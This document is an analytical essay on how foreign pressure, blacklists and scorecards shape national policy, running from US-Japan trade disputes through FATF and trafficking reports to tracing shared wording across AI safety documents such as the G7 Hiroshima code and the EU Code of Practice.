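**Accepted hierarchy.** Schoppa thought Japanese officials came to see their country as the junior partner during the American occupation and the Cold War. The alliance was unequal in status, although it was fairly balanced in material terms because Japan supplied military bases that the United States badly wanted. Strict promotion by seniority kept officials who remembered the occupation in senior posts through the 1980s, and the foreign ministry promoted people who had managed the military alliance. These officials deferred to the United States in trade talks too, even when nobody had threatened to withdraw American troops. Schoppa called this carryover "social linkage".

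**Procedures that seem legitimate.** Threats work better when they are made through procedures that seem legitimate. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, which gave the United States an excuse for acting alone. Japan's farm quotas also broke those rules, which weakened its objections. The Uruguay Round trade talks, which ended in December 1993, removed both advantages. Japan agreed to replace its quotas, and the new World Trade Organization (WTO) got a disputes system in which the losing country could not block a ruling. Japan could already retaliate against American sanctions, but under the new system the sanctions were likely to be illegal and the retaliation legal.

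A government has less reason to concede if it expects the other side to claim later that it promised more. This happened with semiconductors. In 1986 Japan agreed to help foreign chipmakers reach a "goal" of 20% of its market, about double their share at the time. The United States soon began treating the goal as an obligation, and MITI officials had to ask Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. American officials insisted that the Japanese had privately given them a guarantee. The foreign share did reach 20% at the end of 1992, so by the usual measure this was one of the most successful uses of American pressure. But Japanese negotiators also learned from it never to put a number in a trade deal again.

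In 1992 Japanese carmakers announced voluntary plans to buy $19 billion of American-made parts in fiscal year 1994. Two members of the Clinton cabinet then wrote to the Japanese government demanding that it deliver on this "pledge". Robert Zoellick, who had served in the Bush administration, sided with the Japanese, saying "you can't blame the Japanese for not trusting the U.S." American negotiators had also grown less trusting. They complained that when Japan removed one barrier, another appeared behind it, so they wanted to see sales figures instead of new rules.

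Schoppa's evidence for these attitudes is a weak point because it comes mainly from interviews with Japanese officials and politicians between 1992 and 1998, along with their published statements. The interviews began about when the relationship was changing, so they don't directly show what officials thought in 1982, for example. Officials explaining a refusal also have a reason to mention American bad faith, which is a more flattering explanation than calculation. Zoellick's remark is more persuasive because he was on the American side, but it only concerns trust.

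### The break after 1993

Bayard and Elliott's data end in 1992. The Clinton administration, which took office the next year, made different demands from its predecessors and might have failed more often because those demands were harder to meet. Schoppa therefore compared similar demands from before and after 1993 instead of simply counting successes.

The United States had earlier succeeded in getting agreements with numerical targets on semiconductors and car parts. The Clinton administration wanted more such agreements, but Japan refused from the start of the talks. In February 1994 Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa let a summit fail rather than accept targets, and said that the two countries could now deal with each other as grown-ups. In May 1995 Clinton threatened prohibitive tariffs on $6 billion of Japanese luxury cars unless Japan put firm numbers in an agreement on cars and parts.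 The only numbers in the final deal were in the carmakers' own vague plans and in letters that the American government issued alone, and the United States accepted that they were "not commitments". Clinton claimed victory, but according to Schoppa, analysts in both countries called the deal an American defeat. A year later, a joint statement with no market share target replaced the semiconductor agreement.

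Demands for changes in Japanese rules went a little better. The Clinton administration got Japan to let more independent garages into the car repair business. But when the administration opened a Section 301 case over photographic film in the mid-1990s, MITI refused to negotiate under a unilateral threat. The United States took the case to the WTO instead and lost on all the main points in December 1997. So a legitimate procedure can make a threat easier to accept, but it can also rule against the government that made it.

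American pressure helped to produce Japan's stimulus budgets in 1978 and 1987 and its public investment pledge in 1990. In 1993 the Clinton administration reportedly wanted an income tax cut of around 10 trillion yen. But Hosokawa announced a one-year cut of 5.5 trillion yen, and the finance ministry blocked a visit by a senior US Treasury official who wanted to discuss it.

The same author proposed the theory and judged these outcomes, and each type has only a few cases. Still, the results are consistent across all three groups, and the film and luxury car disputes are hard to interpret as American successes.

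The timing also helps separate conditions that Schoppa treats together. Japanese negotiators were already refusing numerical targets in 1993, before the Uruguay Round ended and before the letter about car parts. The semiconductor dispute therefore explains those first refusals better than the WTO does. The new WTO rules fit the film case better, since MITI insisted that the United States take it to a multilateral body.

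### Had Japan simply grown stronger?

A materialist would say that Japan stopped conceding because it no longer had to. It had become richer, was selling more to the rest of Asia, and was lending the United States large amounts of money. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also made American protection less urgent. On this view, officials were describing a change in power when they talked about trust and equality.

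Schoppa's main reply is that Japan was still making concessions after its relative dependence on the United States had fallen. One measure of that dependence is the ratio of Japan's exports to the United States, as a share of Japanese GDP, to American exports to Japan, as a share of American GDP. In 1993 these shares were 2.1% and 0.64%, a ratio of about 3.3. But the ratio had already fallen to 3.5 by 1990, when Japan was making large concessions in the Structural Impediments Initiative, and it had been as low as 3.8 in 1979. If a ratio near 3.5 was enough to let Japan refuse, Japan could have started refusing earlier. American dependence on Japanese lending likewise peaked under Bush, when pressure was still working.

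The end of the Cold War fits the timing better, and Schoppa's argument against this explanation is weaker. Schoppa knew of no case in which the United States had threatened to weaken the alliance to win a trade concession, and pointed out that the United States also came to depend less on its bases in Japan. Both countries continued to value the alliance. But worry about losing American protection may have influenced Japanese officials in 1985 even if no one mentioned it, and an outside observer would find that worry difficult to distinguish from deference.

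In Schoppa's account, power still mattered because Japan's greater strength made refusal possible, while the change in attitudes explains why Japan waited until the 1990s to refuse. The effect of Japan's long recession is unclear, since it could have made concessions more painful or left Japan weaker. Schoppa suggested waiting to see whether Japan became more compliant once the recession ended.

Evidence from other countries supports the point about legitimacy. Pelc (2010), in *Constraining Coercion?*, studied American trade measures from 1975 to 2000 and classed a threat as illegitimate if the United States acted alone when a multilateral route was available. With material pressure held constant, targets were over 34% less likely to concede to an illegitimate threat. Governments that resisted such threats were also 25% less likely to face similar ones over the next five years. The second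 result suggests that governments resist more to avoid inviting further illegitimate threats than out of wounded pride.

*Constraining and supporting effects* (2011), a working paper on all Section 301 cases, found that the United States succeeded more often when it also escalated a dispute through the world trade system. Settlements were more likely early in that process than after a ruling. This is a correlation, and the United States may have taken its stronger cases to the world trade system. The finding fits Schoppa's advice that the United States should go through the WTO, make fewer demands, and choose ones that a significant Japanese faction already supports.

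### Whether gaiatsu was overstated, or has faded

*Beyond the gaiatsu model* (López i Vidal, 2022) argues that scholars have given gaiatsu, or foreign pressure, too much credit for Japanese policy. Some treat American pressure as a constant, although the United States does not press where it has little at stake. Washington also complained for decades that Japan did too little on security, which suggests that Japan did not simply do what Washington wanted. After the Cold War, Japan sponsored regional groupings in Asia that sometimes left the United States out. These examples come from regional diplomacy, so they do not overturn the findings on trade, but they suggest that a record of American demands is not enough to explain how Japan makes policy.

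By 2018 some analysts doubted that pressure still worked even on trade. Japan agreed that year to bilateral talks it had hoped to avoid, but Nadeau (2018), in *The End of Gaiatsu?*, pointed out that it was giving up little. It would offer American farmers no more than it had in an earlier regional trade agreement, and President Trump would hold off tariffs on Japanese cars while the talks continued. Nadeau thought Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was limiting the damage until conditions improved.

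The events of 2025 make it hard to argue that gaiatsu has disappeared. Some estimates in CSIS's *Japan's Response to Trump 2.0* suggested that the Trump administration's planned tariffs could cut Japan's GDP by as much as 0.7–0.8%, while the economy grows by only about 0.5% a year. In July Japan promised a huge investment in the United States in return for a 15% tariff. Bloomberg's *How Trump Got a $900 Billion Promise From Japan and South Korea* (2025) describes both countries as having little room to manoeuvre. Schoppa's theory would have predicted more resistance to a unilateral threat. The most likely explanation is the size of the threat, since the one in 1995 covered only $6 billion of luxury cars.

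Even so, Japan had some say over what it gave. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba noted that it had not agreed to export quotas or to cuts in its tariffs on American goods, according to a briefing from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Assessing the U.S.-Japan Trade Deal Announcement* reports that Ishiba also said Japan's investment would go to industries important for economic security, including semiconductors and AI. The two governments then spent months arguing over the details. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Unprecedented U.S.–Japan Strategic Trade and Investment Agreement* (2025) put the investment at "over $550 billion", to be spent as the United States directed, while CSIS described a promise of "up to" that amount. The semiconductor dispute had also begun with ambiguity about a number.

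## Cross-national statistics on blacklists and scorecards

The trade disputes cannot show what Japan would have done without pressure from Washington. With statistics on many countries, researchers can get closer to an answer by checking whether governments under pressure adopted a policy more often or sooner than others. To do this, they need a record of which governments came under pressure and when. Diplomats rarely publish one, but blacklists and public scorecards provide this information.

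Good cross-national records exist for two campaigns that began in Washington, one against money laundering and terrorist financing and the other against human trafficking. Both aimed to get governments to pass a criminal law, which is easy to date and count.

### From a list to a law

In the 1980s the United States made money laundering a crime, then worried that its banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries did not do the same. In 1989 it set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with the rest of the G7 and several other governments. FATF writes standards for laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has only 39 member countries, and its standards are not legally binding. Julia Morse, a political scientist, said in a 2023 talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* that many more countries promised to follow the standards through regional bodies, after what she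 called "an early coercive process".

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how a country gets on FATF's list. A team of about five experts visits for roughly ten business days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and have the final say over its wording. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing and gets some time to show progress. If it makes too little progress, FATF names it in a public statement issued every February, June and October.

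Most of these countries go on the "grey list", which means they are working with FATF to fix the problems. The grey list carries no formal restrictions. For countries on the "black list", FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* urges all governments to require extra checks on transactions and, in the most serious cases, to take counter-measures. Only Iran and North Korea had really faced counter-measures when Morse spoke.

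Morse studied whether listing led countries to pass a strong law against financing terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime in 2001. About 20 had a strong law in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF issued its first list of the current kind in February 2010, near the start of that rise. Morse compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to pass such a law. After 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of having one, while almost every listed country did. She estimated that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

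These figures are consistent if "eight times" refers to the rate at which countries without a law pass one, the usual measure in such studies. If 25% of unlisted countries pass a law within five years, 75% do not. At eight times that rate, about 10% (0.75⁸) would still have no law after five years, so about 90% would have passed one.

The listed countries also started behind. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed already had a strong law, compared with none of those it later listed. Some of the listed countries then overtook Germany and Brazil, which were not on the list. This is hard to explain if governments were only responding to the threat of terrorism. But FATF also tells each listed country which defects to fix before it can leave the list, so some of the effect may come from clear instructions and a deadline.

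Morse thinks most of the pressure comes from banks. Regulators require banks to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, and fines for failing to do so came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The rules don't specify which countries are risky, so banks use the FATF list as one input. Payments to and from a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks are affected first, and they ask their own government to regulate their industry more strictly, sometimes before senior politicians have heard of FATF.

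International bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list, then fell steeply after FATF threatened a higher level of listing. Filipinos working abroad also had to pay more to send money home, and the companies that handle these transfers became important advocates of a new law.

Countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. This supports the banking explanation, though countries with large banking sectors may also have more officials who know how to draft a financial law. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, adds two conditions: the body issuing the list has to be a credible judge of policy, and the countries on it have to be competing for capital.

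In Japan, American negotiators did best where a domestic faction already wanted what they were asking for. A FATF listing can create such a faction by giving banks a reason to want a law they would otherwise resist.

### Whether listing costs a country money

Researchers disagree about the financial step in this chain. Lagarda and Verastegui review several earlier studies that found little effect. One, by Robert Kudrle, covered 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic effect on their share of global finance. Another, of 126 countries, found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign claims. But in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, though the number they sent did not change consistently. The study used monthly data from SWIFT, the messaging system that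 connects banks.

Lagarda and Verastegui's own data cover 86 countries, 45 of which went on the grey list. They estimate that listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. They also looked for a sudden change at the moment of publication and found that inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points. The listing probably caused this drop if everything else that affects capital flows changed smoothly around that date. Countries that left the list regained only 40–70% of what they had lost.

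Their figures cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved through cryptocurrency or informal transfer networks. They also acknowledge that results in this field depend heavily on which countries a study includes and how it defines listing. Listing seems likely to reduce inflows, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. This uncertainty weakens Morse's argument about laws less than it might seem to, because ministers and bankers have to act on the loss they expect, so a belief that listing is ruinous would produce the same legislation even if it were false.

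### Laws with little use

In *The Money Laundry*, Sharman (2011) points out that more countries have standardised anti-money-laundering policies than have armed forces. He doubts that the policies do much. To test them, he tried to buy the kind of untraceable shell companies that global standards expressly forbid, and had no difficulty. He concluded that the policies had few benefits and high costs, especially for poor countries.

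Governments had other reasons to adopt the rules. In Sharman's account, officials from poor countries absorbed the policy through international networks, and foreign banks later began to treat it as a sign that a country was generally safe to deal with. The policy was "functionally useless but symbolically valuable" for a developing country, which adopted it nominally to reassure bankers. Morse raised a milder version of the point when she asked why a country like Fiji, which may have little financial crime, should need such laws.

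Evidence published after Sharman's book also suggests that countries adopt laws they don't fully enforce. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's directive to make money laundering a crime. But in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. According to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, FATF's 2025 review found major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing in nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed. More than 100 countries already had a strong law on terrorist financing a decade earlier.

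There is some evidence on the other side. Morse said that countries suffered fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after passing a comprehensive law. She also warned that a government worried enough to pass one is probably taking other measures too, so the law may not have caused the decline. Nobody has good data on how much money laundering there is.

FATF has tried to respond by rating how well laws work as well as whether they exist. Its latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, gives effectiveness more weight. Morse noted that there is no agreement on what an effective law looks like, which will make a failing grade easier to dispute than when grades depended on whether parliament had passed a law.

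### The trafficking scorecard

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual Trafficking in Persons Report, which grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. A country with a bad grade can in principle lose American aid, but this has rarely happened because of waivers and sanctions already in place.

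*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) studied whether these grades led countries to make trafficking a crime. Fewer than 10% of countries had such a law when the reports began, and about 70% did by the time of the study. To count, a law had to cover both sex and labour trafficking, protect men as well as women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years. The data run from 2000 to 2011, and the main estimates include about 160 countries, of which roughly 100 passed a law in that time.

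Kelley and Simmons used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a given characteristic multiplies the yearly chance of acting among countries that have not yet acted. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as countries outside it. If unmonitored countries had a 3% chance of passing a law each year, about 22% would do so within eight years. At 3.6 times that annual chance, about 60% would.

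The grade also mattered. The ranges below come from two versions of the model.

| Grade | Annual likelihood of criminalising, relative to countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6–3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7–1.9 times (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6–4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2–8.2 times |

Kelley and Simmons attribute the Tier 1 result to governments protecting a good reputation. A country's first drop to the watch list or Tier 3 had no clear effect in the following year but doubled its chance of legislating by the third year. This delay is plausible given how long parliaments take to pass laws.

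Money explains little of this. American aid by itself had little effect on whether a country passed a law. Monitoring seemed to work even on countries that received no aid, and countries that passed a law did not get more aid afterwards. Embarrassment may explain more. When the United States moved Pakistan off the watch list, Pakistan's interior ministry issued a press release crediting its minister and saying the country's international standing had improved.

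Neighbours had about as much influence as the United States. A country in a region where every government had already criminalised trafficking was three to four times as likely to do so as one in a region where none had. Some of the American effect may therefore have been indirect, since each country that gave in to the United States made its neighbours more likely to follow.

The study measured laws, not prosecutions. Kelley and Simmons argue that a law often makes enforcement possible, but they acknowledge that the grading may miss selective compliance. A criminal law may also have been the easiest thing to ask for. In a lecture covered by The Daily Princetonian (*Simmons gives lecture on human trafficking*, 2014), Simmons explained that laws on prosecution are much more common than laws protecting victims because fighting crime gives the state more power, whereas a victim-protection law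 gives it obligations.

To determine whether a country had a law, the researchers used sources including State Department reports, United Nations material and a database of legislation. Using the State Department's reports is a weakness, because it may have made them more likely to find laws in monitored countries.

### Who gets picked, and who moves early

A list will look more powerful than it is if the sponsor picks countries that were about to act anyway. The US government seems to have done something like this at least once, when it put Jordan on the watch list to speed up a long-stalled law.

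To check whether this was common, Kelley and Simmons first modelled which countries were included in the report and which got bad grades. Inclusion depended mainly on how much trafficking a country had and how much information was available about it. Trade with the United States, American aid and national wealth made no difference. Bad grades went more often to corrupt and less democratic countries, which should have been harder to influence. But they also went more often to countries that had ratified the UN's trafficking protocol and had more groups campaigning on the issue, and those countries may well have been readier to legislate.

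The estimates account for ratification, and the main results survived when Kelley and Simmons dropped the first four years, the EU countries, or the countries that were always in Tier 1 or always in Tier 3. Checks like these can't rule out private knowledge, because an American embassy may know about a coming bill that no dataset records. Kelley and Simmons say that their statistics can't settle causation.

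FATF has less freedom to pick easy targets because eligibility depends on the number of failing ratings. The grace period probably biases the results the other way, because it removes countries that were willing and able to improve and leaves the slower ones to be listed.

A list also looks weaker than it is when countries act early to avoid being put on it. Suppose FATF warns ten countries. Four pass a law in time to avoid listing, and five of the other six pass one after being listed. Among ten countries that were never warned, two pass a law. A researcher who compares listed with unlisted countries counts the four early movers as unlisted, and finds that 5 of 6 listed countries acted (83%) against 6 of 14 unlisted ones (43%), a gap of 40 percentage points. Comparing warned with unwarned countries shows the warning's real effect, which is 90% against 20%, a gap of 70 points.

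Some banks also seem to have started adjusting before the formal listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found somewhat larger effects when they dated the shock to earlier public announcements instead of the listing.

We can also learn little from these studies about powerful countries. The grey list has included Greece, Indonesia, Panama and Turkey. The United States has never been on it, although Morse noted that US laws on trusts and real estate help people hide money there. An effect measured on countries that a club of rich governments is willing to embarrass may not apply to Japan or the EU, which matter most in AI.

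### What a list would need to work for AI

These results would carry over to AI safety only if there were a standard precise enough to show when a government has failed to meet it, a regular review, and third parties with their own reasons to punish failure. As of late 2026, AI has parts of the first two and very little of the third.

Governments use much of the same language about AI, but they have no agreed way to say that a country has fallen short. The G7's Hiroshima code is addressed to companies, and the Carolina Principles commit ministers only to aims that nearly any government would have. A grader could check whether a country has a safety institute, but then a country would get credit even if its institute did no work.

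The OECD has surveyed national AI strategies, summits have met every six to twelve months, and the safety institutes test models, but none of these grades governments pass or fail on a fixed schedule. FATF's timetable would be hard to copy. Its reviews take more than six months from visit to verdict, and a round lasts nearly six years. That pace suits banking law better than rules for models that developers replace every few months. The annual trafficking report is a more realistic template, and it took only one government with embassies and a budget to produce.

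The biggest obstacle to an AI safety blacklist is the lack of third parties with a reason to act on it. Banks act on the FATF list because their own regulators fine them for failing to catch dirty money. No regulator fines a cloud company or an investor for dealing with a country that doesn't test AI models. The EU's AI Act gives companies a strong reason to meet European rules, but it penalizes the company that breaks them, not the government of the country where the company is based.

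The trafficking case suggests that scorecards can work without market punishment if the press and campaign groups care enough. But nearly everyone agrees that trafficking is wrong, and there is no such agreement about governments that decline to test AI models. Kelley and Simmons leave open whether scorecards work on subjects with less moral weight. They also stress that the grader needs credibility, which the United States would have trouble establishing after reversing its own position.

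Third parties are also hard to stop once they start applying pressure. After FATF listings, some foreign banks left small economies permanently, and FATF has since had to urge banks not to cut off whole countries. If the US government had recruited investors or insurers in 2024 to punish countries without safety institutes, they might have continued after US policy changed.

A list would suit Washington's current request better. The United States already publishes a watch list of countries that it thinks protect intellectual property poorly, and it could do the same for countries with burdensome AI rules. New regulators and licensing laws are easy to count. But AI companies would have a commercial reason to invest elsewhere with or without a list, so researchers would struggle to separate the effect of American pressure from ordinary competition for investment.

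## Tracing the wording of AI safety documents across governments

Researchers can trace how AI safety ideas spread between governments by comparing documents. They cannot repeat the money-laundering studies, because nobody publishes a blacklist for AI safety. Officials drafting a new text usually start from an older one and keep traces of it, such as an odd phrase, a number or a list in the same order. Researchers pick one of these traces, find the documents that contain it, put them in order of date, and check who helped draft more than one of them.

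### How much a match proves

Software can do some of the tracing. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of AI companies' privacy policies. Its program ignored unchanged sentences and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. It counted the old sentence as modified if the pair's similarity score was above 0.5, and as deleted otherwise. The study also found that companies copied clauses from each other and then edited them.

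A common way to calculate such a score is to double the amount of matching text and divide by the combined length of the two sentences. For example, an item about cyberattacks appears in a White House document of July 2023 and a G7 document of October 2023. The first version has 38 words, the second has 39, and they share 37 words in the same order. Counting by words, the score is 2 × 37 / (38 + 39), or about 0.96, which is far higher than drafters would reach without seeing each other's work.

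A long passage shared by two documents shows that one drafter had the other's text, or that both had a third. Dates usually show which came first. But the shared wording doesn't explain why the drafter used it. An official may copy a clause because a foreign government demanded it, because companies have already accepted it, or because there is little time to write a new one. Shared wording also doesn't show that anyone carries out the clause. A low similarity score doesn't prove that two documents were written independently, since a drafter can take an idea and reword it completely.

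### From the White House to European law

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In the same document, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

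The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists twenty governments that the administration had already consulted, including those of the other six G7 countries. According to the fact sheet, the United States wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process.

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October. Much of it repeats the American text. The item on cyberattacks has 27 consecutive words in common with the original, and a clause on employees who might steal a model has 20. The code also has phrases left over from the American text, such as "Organizations making these commitments", which only make sense in a document that companies have signed. The code itself is guidance for organisations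 anywhere, most of which had signed nothing, and it mostly sets out what they "should" do. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, confirms that the code builds on the White House commitments.

So the American commitments were a source for the code, and the administration had wanted an international code, but it is unclear whether it had to press anyone. The G7 had started the Hiroshima process in May, two months before the companies made their commitments, and the consultations may have brought other governments' ideas into the American text as well as spreading American ones. Other governments also influenced the code. It refers to the "placement on the market" of AI systems, a term from EU product law, and it adds threats to democracy and privacy to the list of risks.

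CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* found that the code aligned closely with existing policies in every G7 country. If so, no member had to give up much to accept it. The American text also had the advantage that the leading companies had already agreed to it, so everyone knew it fell within Washington's win-set, in Putnam's terms.

The list of risks then entered European law through the AI Act, which EU legislators were finishing in late 2023. Recital 110, one of the paragraphs that explain the law, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified. It repeats several of the G7's additions, including a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The White House document refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the G7 version and the recital both omit the comma after "design". This shared error is evidence of copying, because drafters working separately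 might both think of biological weapons but would be unlikely to drop the same comma.

The last document in this line is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which tells developers how to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter cites recital 110 and names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier versions of the first three appear in the American list, where loss of control is described as a model's capacity to "self-replicate". The American list also included bias and discrimination, which are not among the four, although developers must still consider discrimination when looking for further risks.

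### The companies' own contribution

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, after the G7 code and before the European one, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All seven of the original American companies signed, as did companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Zhipu from China.

One paragraph of the Seoul text restates the eight White House commitments in their original order, which the G7 had changed. Eight items can be arranged in 40,320 ways. The odds of a coincidence are better than 1 in 40,320, since any drafter might begin with testing and end with social benefits, but a coincidence is still hard to believe. The Seoul drafters probably had the G7 code in front of them too, because both texts refer to "the world's greatest challenges" where the White House text has "society's greatest challenges".

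The most demanding part of the Seoul text originated with AI companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. A few companies had begun to publish such frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The British government then encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. The European code later made a "Safety and Security Framework" its first commitment, so the idea reached Brussels by way of London and Seoul. By METR's count, only twelve companies had published a framework, although twenty had promised to.

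The companies took part most regularly, signing the Washington and Seoul texts and commenting on drafts of the European code in Brussels. The American government was present for the first two texts, but independent experts led the drafting of the European code. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also chaired the scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. A government that accepted this wording may have been responding to American companies or to a small group of experts, and neither would count as pressure from the American government.

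### Three practices in four documents

Comparing the documents practice by practice shows how much of the substance survived. Model weights, in the third column, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its dangerous behaviour.

| Document | Testing before release | Security of model weights | Incident reporting |
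|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases of the most powerful models | Access only for staff who need it, secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats | None, though companies share information on dangerous capabilities |
| G7, October 2023 | Internal and independent testing at several stages, as something organisations "should" do | Similar measures, some of them only as examples | Added, without a deadline or a named recipient |
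| UK government (Seoul), May 2024 | Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and no release above the company's own risk thresholds | Kept in brief | Dropped |
| European Commission, July 2025 | Independent outside testing, with two exceptions | Detailed technical measures | Added, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

The United States weakened the wording on testing before any foreign government did. In September 2023 the administration published a second version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), under which companies had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The G7 used the phrase "as appropriate" in its version a month later.

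The G7 added incident reporting, but the Seoul text left it out, as one would expect if the Seoul drafters had worked mainly from the White House list. It reappeared in the EU because the AI Act requires it.

The European code turned general promises into instructions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the full text online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they search and cannot find any, or the model is about as safe as one that has already passed. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

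Under the code, a company should be able to protect its model weights from attackers including a group of about ten professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must encrypt its stored weights and check at least every six months who has access to them. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The code refers developers to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, for guidance on security, so it still drew on American work long after the White House had lost interest.

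Although the code is voluntary, the duties behind it are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. So an American list that was not binding in the United States helped to shape a European regime that can penalise American companies. In this reverse of nominal adoption, the practices gained force abroad because the EU was passing a law anyway and needed content for it.

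### The compute threshold

Numbers are easier to trace between documents than clauses. In October 2023, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers to report to the government on any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Reaching that threshold would take about four months with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

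President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a law that imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of the largest models. The law also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which makes copying almost certain.

South Korea's case is less clear. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 but left the threshold to a later decree. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that the science ministry's first draft of the decree, in September 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations per second. The unit must be a mistake, because it measures a computer's speed, while the act refers to the total computation used in training. A computer that fast would also need 100 billion of the chips described above.

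The Korean threshold of 10²⁶ may come from the American order, but a match between round numbers is weak evidence of copying. A ministry that wants a power of ten covering only the very largest models might have about three candidates. If copying always produced 10²⁶ and independent choice produced it one time in three, the match would only triple the odds of copying.

Korean officials did have another model to hand. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under its rules. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. A Korean ministry that wanted to spare its own industry had good reason to prefer the higher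 number, and Lee notes that Korean lawmakers describe 80–90% of the act as promoting industry. (The ministry also put off fines for at least a year.)

Washington probably did not demand the number, since the order containing it had not been in force for more than seven months. American pressure could still have had an indirect effect if Korean officials chose the looser of two foreign standards to avoid a quarrel. The choice of number would fit either that motive or ordinary concern for Korean companies.

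### Wording that started in Japan

Influence has also run the other way. When Japan chaired the G7 in 2016, its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed eight principles for AI researchers and developers: safety, security, privacy, ethics, transparency, accountability, controllability and user assistance. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that the principles laid a foundation for later talks in the G7 and OECD and were reflected in the OECD's 2019 AI Principles.

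The dates fit, and Japan had the opportunity to influence the OECD text. It belongs to both organisations, and in 2017 the ministry issued a longer version of its principles expressly "for International Discussions". The wording is weaker evidence. Transparency, safety, security and accountability all appear in the OECD's headings, but almost anyone writing principles for AI would think of them. The more distinctive principles, controllability and user assistance, are not in those headings. Yoshinaga's source for the link is a report by the ministry's own expert conference, which had an interest in claiming influence. Japan probably influenced the OECD text, but the evidence is much weaker than a match of 27 consecutive words.

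Japan could not have imposed principles on the United States in 2016, but it chaired the G7, had a draft, and faced little competition because few governments had yet written anything about AI. The OECD principles then became the stated basis of the Hiroshima code, so Japan may have received some of its own ideas back seven years later in American wording.

### Crosswalks

Governments sometimes compare their own texts using a crosswalk, a table that matches each item in one framework to the nearest item in another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It then worked with Singapore on a crosswalk to Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, completed in October 2023, and with Japan on crosswalks to the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business, completed in 2024.

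A crosswalk, which is a table that translates between two frameworks, is better evidence that a country kept its own approach than that it adopted the American one. If Singapore had adopted the NIST framework, it would not need a table to translate between that framework and its own AI Verify. Singapore also launched AI Verify in 2022, before NIST finished its framework.

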